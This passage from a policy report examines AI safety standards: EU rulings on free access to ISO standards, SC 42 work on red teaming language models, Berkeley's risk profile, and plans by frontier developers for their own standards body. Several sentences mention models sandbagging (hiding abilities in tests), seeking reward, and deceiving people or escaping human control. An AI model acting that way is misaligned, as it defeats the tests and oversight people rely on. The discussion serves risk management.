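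European courts have begun to change the rules on paid access, though only for standards with a role in EU law. In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four European standards linked to laws on toys and chemicals. *Is it really all about the money* recounts that the Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of CEN, which owned the copyright. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. CEN and CENELEC stressed in *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024) that the judgment left their copyright intact. The campaigners' lawyers said the judgment would require "a full reset" of the European system, according to Euronews (2024).

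The Commission then decided to release some ISO and IEC standards as well, and the two organisations sued in December 2024. In the General Court's *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), they argue that the 2024 judgment covered only European standards and that disclosure would seriously damage their commercial interests. They also object that the Commission would give copies to people anywhere in the world and offered no fair compensation. No judgment has been reported yet.

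A later case has weakened one of these arguments and strengthened another. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation had challenged the ISO methods that an EU directive prescribes for measuring cigarette emissions. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people must have free access to such standards (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). The principle of free access therefore covers some ISO standards as well as European ones. But the Court also said the EU must bear the cost, especially where intellectual property rights protect the standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026) again noted that the Court had not ruled on copyright itself.

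Access can still be slow in practice. In August 2026 the European Ombudsman opened a case about the European Commission's failure to decide on a request for ISO standards in Spanish (*The failure of the European Commission to take a final decision*, 2026).

The rulings do not make ISO/IEC 23894 free to access, because they concern standards that EU law relies on, and the Commission had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act when it replied to the Ombudsman. If it later cites a European version of a WG 3 document, there would be a strong case for free access to that text. The Commission maintains that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, so even then the public could read the finished standard but not see how the committee arrived at it.

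ISO's argument about money has some merit. If sales income fell and nothing replaced it, standards bodies might depend more on the companies that can afford to take part, which would increase industry influence. Public funding, as in the Court's 2026 ruling, avoids this, but so far the ruling covers only standards that EU law refers to.

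## Proposals to extend, supplement or bypass the ISO/IEC work

Some AI safety researchers have joined SC 42 to write standards for frontier AI. Others publish free guidance to fill gaps in the ISO/IEC documents, or want ISO and IEC to leave fast-moving technical questions to other organisations. Three of the largest AI developers plan to set up their own standards body.

### Working inside SC 42

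James Gealy leads standards work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks. He has 15 years' experience testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus. He edits the SC 42 specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 and leads a new project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). He also co-edits the European standard on AI risk management in JTC 21.

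TS 42119-8 will give requirements and guidance for assessing the quality of generative AI systems that take a text prompt and return text. In ISO's summary, quality includes safety. The methods include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The AI Standards Hub describes the specification's subject as the benchmarking and red teaming of advanced language models. It is a joint project with the software engineering subcommittee, so it falls outside WG 3. According to DIN, work began on 12 September 2025. ISO lists the project as newly registered, with a working group draft.

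This specification could fill one of the main gaps in ISO/IEC 23894, which leaves testing methods to other documents. The company with the biology model could use it to plan its attempts to extract weapons instructions and to report the results in a form that outsiders can compare. It might do less to expose the reward-seeking model, because red teamers would have no reason to test for behaviour they did not suspect. The restriction to text could also be a problem for testing AI agents that run programs and change files.

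The other project is broader and at a much earlier stage. It is a preliminary work item, so SC 42 has not yet approved a standard on the subject. The item seems to cover the general safety topic that Filip had listed as outstanding for WG 3, though Z/Yen places it in SC 42 without naming a working group. If the project took all the time the October rules allow, its standard would be ready for approval in about 2031.

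MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops open benchmarks for AI, also contributes to TS 42119-8. According to MLCommons, two other parts of the 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. It is helping to write ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to implement the management standard 42001. It wants this guidance to have developers run benchmarks throughout a system's life instead of once at the end.

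This arrangement could ease the criticisms about speed and access. MLCommons can revise a benchmark without an international ballot, so a standard that cites the benchmark could stay useful for longer. Anyone with relevant expertise can help develop the benchmarks without joining a national committee, and the benchmarks are open even though the standards that cite them cost money. But the two existing documents cite the benchmarks only as examples, so a developer can follow either document and use a weaker test.

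Gealy's position is some evidence against the claim that industry controls SC 42, since a small non-profit has won a leading role in two of the committee's projects. But an editor cannot overrule the committee, and other experts and national bodies could remove any demanding requirement from the text.

### Adding to ISO/IEC 23894

Researchers outside the committees can publish guidance without waiting for a vote. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the general guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's risk management framework for developers of large general-purpose models. The profile, from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, follows the NIST framework in dividing the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It sets nine high-priority steps as the minimum for any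 developer that uses it.

One of these steps, labelled Map 1.5, is to set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks. ISO/IEC 23894 lets the company set these limits, but the profile adds NIST's recommendation that if catastrophic risks are present, the company should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them.

For the company with the biology model, this would rule out accepting a catastrophic risk in exchange for sales. The company would first identify foreseeable misuses of the model, such as the profile's example of the spread of biological weapons. It would then consider whether the consequences could be catastrophic, and have red teams look for dangerous capabilities. Before each major stage of development or release, it would use the results to decide whether to go ahead. The company would keep a good deal of discretion, because it would still have to judge when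 a risk becomes catastrophic and when it has managed that risk well enough.

The profile also covers misalignment in more detail than ISO/IEC 23894. Its list of factors that could lead to severe harm includes a model's ability to deceive people and the loss of human understanding and control. The 2025 version adds material on "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. The profile recommends that developers track important risks they cannot yet measure, such as badly specified objectives. A company that suspected its model of seeking reward would therefore keep tracking the problem even without a reliable test for it.

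The profile is free, and Berkeley can revise it quickly. The January 2025 version already included actions from NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI, but Barrett and colleagues left AI agents for a future version. The profile has less authority than an International Standard because no national bodies have voted on it. A government citing it in a regulation could not point to the same international agreement.

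### Problems that a committee could and could not solve

Critics who want SC 42 to write detailed rules on catastrophic risk need to know which rules the evidence can support. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 unresolved questions, grouped by the stages of the risk management process in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. It builds on the 2025 comparison of standards and developers' frameworks by Ziosi and colleagues. Gealy worked on both, and the 2026 paper had contributors from the AI Standards Lab, which drafts material for standards committees.

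The paper sorts the questions by why they remain open. Some remain open because researchers have not agreed on a method. For example, they do not know how to design capability tests that stay valid and reproducible as models improve. A small change in the wording of a prompt can alter a score. Testers may also underestimate what a model can do by giving it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. A committee could vote for one testing method, but this would not make the results reliable.

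In other cases, frontier AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management. In the UK's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers instead mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and these often omit external factors such as who might want to misuse the model. How to define acceptable risk for frontier AI in terms of actual harm remains an open question.

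The remaining problems are failures to apply widely accepted methods. Risk guidance commonly recommends considering misuse as well as intended uses, but most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

The paper attributes only about 8 of the 39 questions to a lack of consensus. It classes 18 as conflicts with established risk management and 12 as poor implementation. This weakens one possible defence of SC 42, that it must wait for scientific consensus before it can say anything specific about frontier AI.

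"Marginal risk" is a good example of a problem SC 42 could work on now. Developers measure it against different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, total risk can become very high without any company reporting a large increase. A committee could agree on a common baseline without a scientific breakthrough, though companies might well object to the one it chose.

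Ziosi and colleagues name standards bodies among the best-placed organisations for 12 of the 39 questions, including this one. The others include how much access outside testers should have and how to define a reportable incident. None of the 12 is about designing capability tests or changing a model's behaviour, which the paper leaves mainly to developers, researchers and independent evaluators.

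### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi reach a similar conclusion from their interviews. They argue that traditional standards bodies such as ISO and IEC should deal with well-established, higher-level ("trailing-edge") problems rather than try to standardise the frontier. These bodies would form partnerships with faster organisations that write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications. Consortia such as MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum already produce such material, as do AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks.

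Under this arrangement, an ISO/IEC standard might require the company with the biology model to set a danger threshold in advance, test the model before release and record the results. A safety institute would supply the tests and replace them when they were no longer adequate for newer models. The standard could then stay in place for years even if the tests changed every few months.

The partnerships could also reduce duplication. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few organisations adopt international AI standards partly because consortia and governments publish similar documents. This overlap also lets a company pick the set of rules that suits it best. Roberts and Ziosi think a clearer division of labour would make this harder.

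The UK's AI Security Institute has begun work that fits the proposal. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says that recent progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems. The institute plans to work with the companies and others to develop best practice. This could later inform formal standards, but the institute does not intend to impose requirements.

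The proposal addresses the criticism about speed well, and it would probably improve access, since consortia and institutes can publish their tests free. It is less convincing on industry influence, because a standard that requires a "suitable" test for biological weapons leaves the most important decision to whoever writes the test. If that is a consortium of developers, the companies could lose influence over the ISO/IEC text and still decide in practice which models pass. A government institute would be more independent, though the UK's institute also relies on partnership with industry.

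### Standards from the developers

OpenAI proposed a US-led international version of this work in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that standard-setting would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies, and build on the existing network of safety institutes.

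The proposal is partly about recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI suggests three subjects for the standards:

- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company
- how people should oversee this research, and which automated processes should trigger an immediate human review
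- how companies should classify, track and report incidents, using common levels of severity

Work on these subjects, especially incident reporting, would fill gaps in the ISO/IEC documents. But the standards would not create a licensing system or require anyone to approve a model before its release. Like ISO/IEC 23894, they would be voluntary unless a government chose to put them into law.

OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular companies or countries, and that independent experts and academics should have a say. But OpenAI has a direct interest in the outcome, because strict rules on automated research could slow its plans. The same document says that building an automated AI researcher is part of one of the company's main goals.

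The network would also represent far fewer countries than SC 42. Constantin names ten besides the United States: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. A smaller group whose members already test models could probably agree on technical standards faster. However, China is not on the list, and Chinese developers would have little reason to follow rules that their government did not help write.

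In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it contributes to a range of standards efforts. It also describes the work of the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices compatible across organisations and countries.

The plan for a separate standards body began with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. Its model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Hassabis wanted substantial funding, mostly from industry, for skilled staff and large-scale testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic.

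The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to continue without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. By the end of September, the companies had not announced a chief executive or said how the body would enforce its rules. OpenAI has separately promised to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support".

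A body like this would draw on the expertise of developers such as OpenAI that are largely absent from SC 42. It could also write tests much faster than an international committee, and its rules would have to suit only frontier developers.

But the planned authority would make the problem of industry influence worse. In SC 42, a company that wants to weaken a requirement has to persuade other experts and then enough national bodies. The companies subject to the planned authority's rules would found it and probably be its main funders. FINRA is a poor precedent for this because it works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

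The founders could distort the rules in their own interest by agreeing on tests that their models easily pass, or by choosing procedures too expensive for smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so Gomez is not a neutral critic, but the concern about who writes the rules is reasonable. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

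Ziosi and colleagues note in *Open Problems* that in many early AI audits, the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what the audit would cover, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. An independent authority that certified auditors could reduce this problem, but if developers controlled the authority, they would have a say in who was allowed to audit them. The remedies the paper collects include paying for audits from a common fund, having a regulator assign auditors in rotation, and giving auditors a legal right to publish critical findings.

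As a further safeguard based on Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour, SC 42 could write requirements for the auditors who check frontier models, as it already has for those who certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. The developers' authority would then write the tests, and national bodies would decide how independent the auditors had to be.
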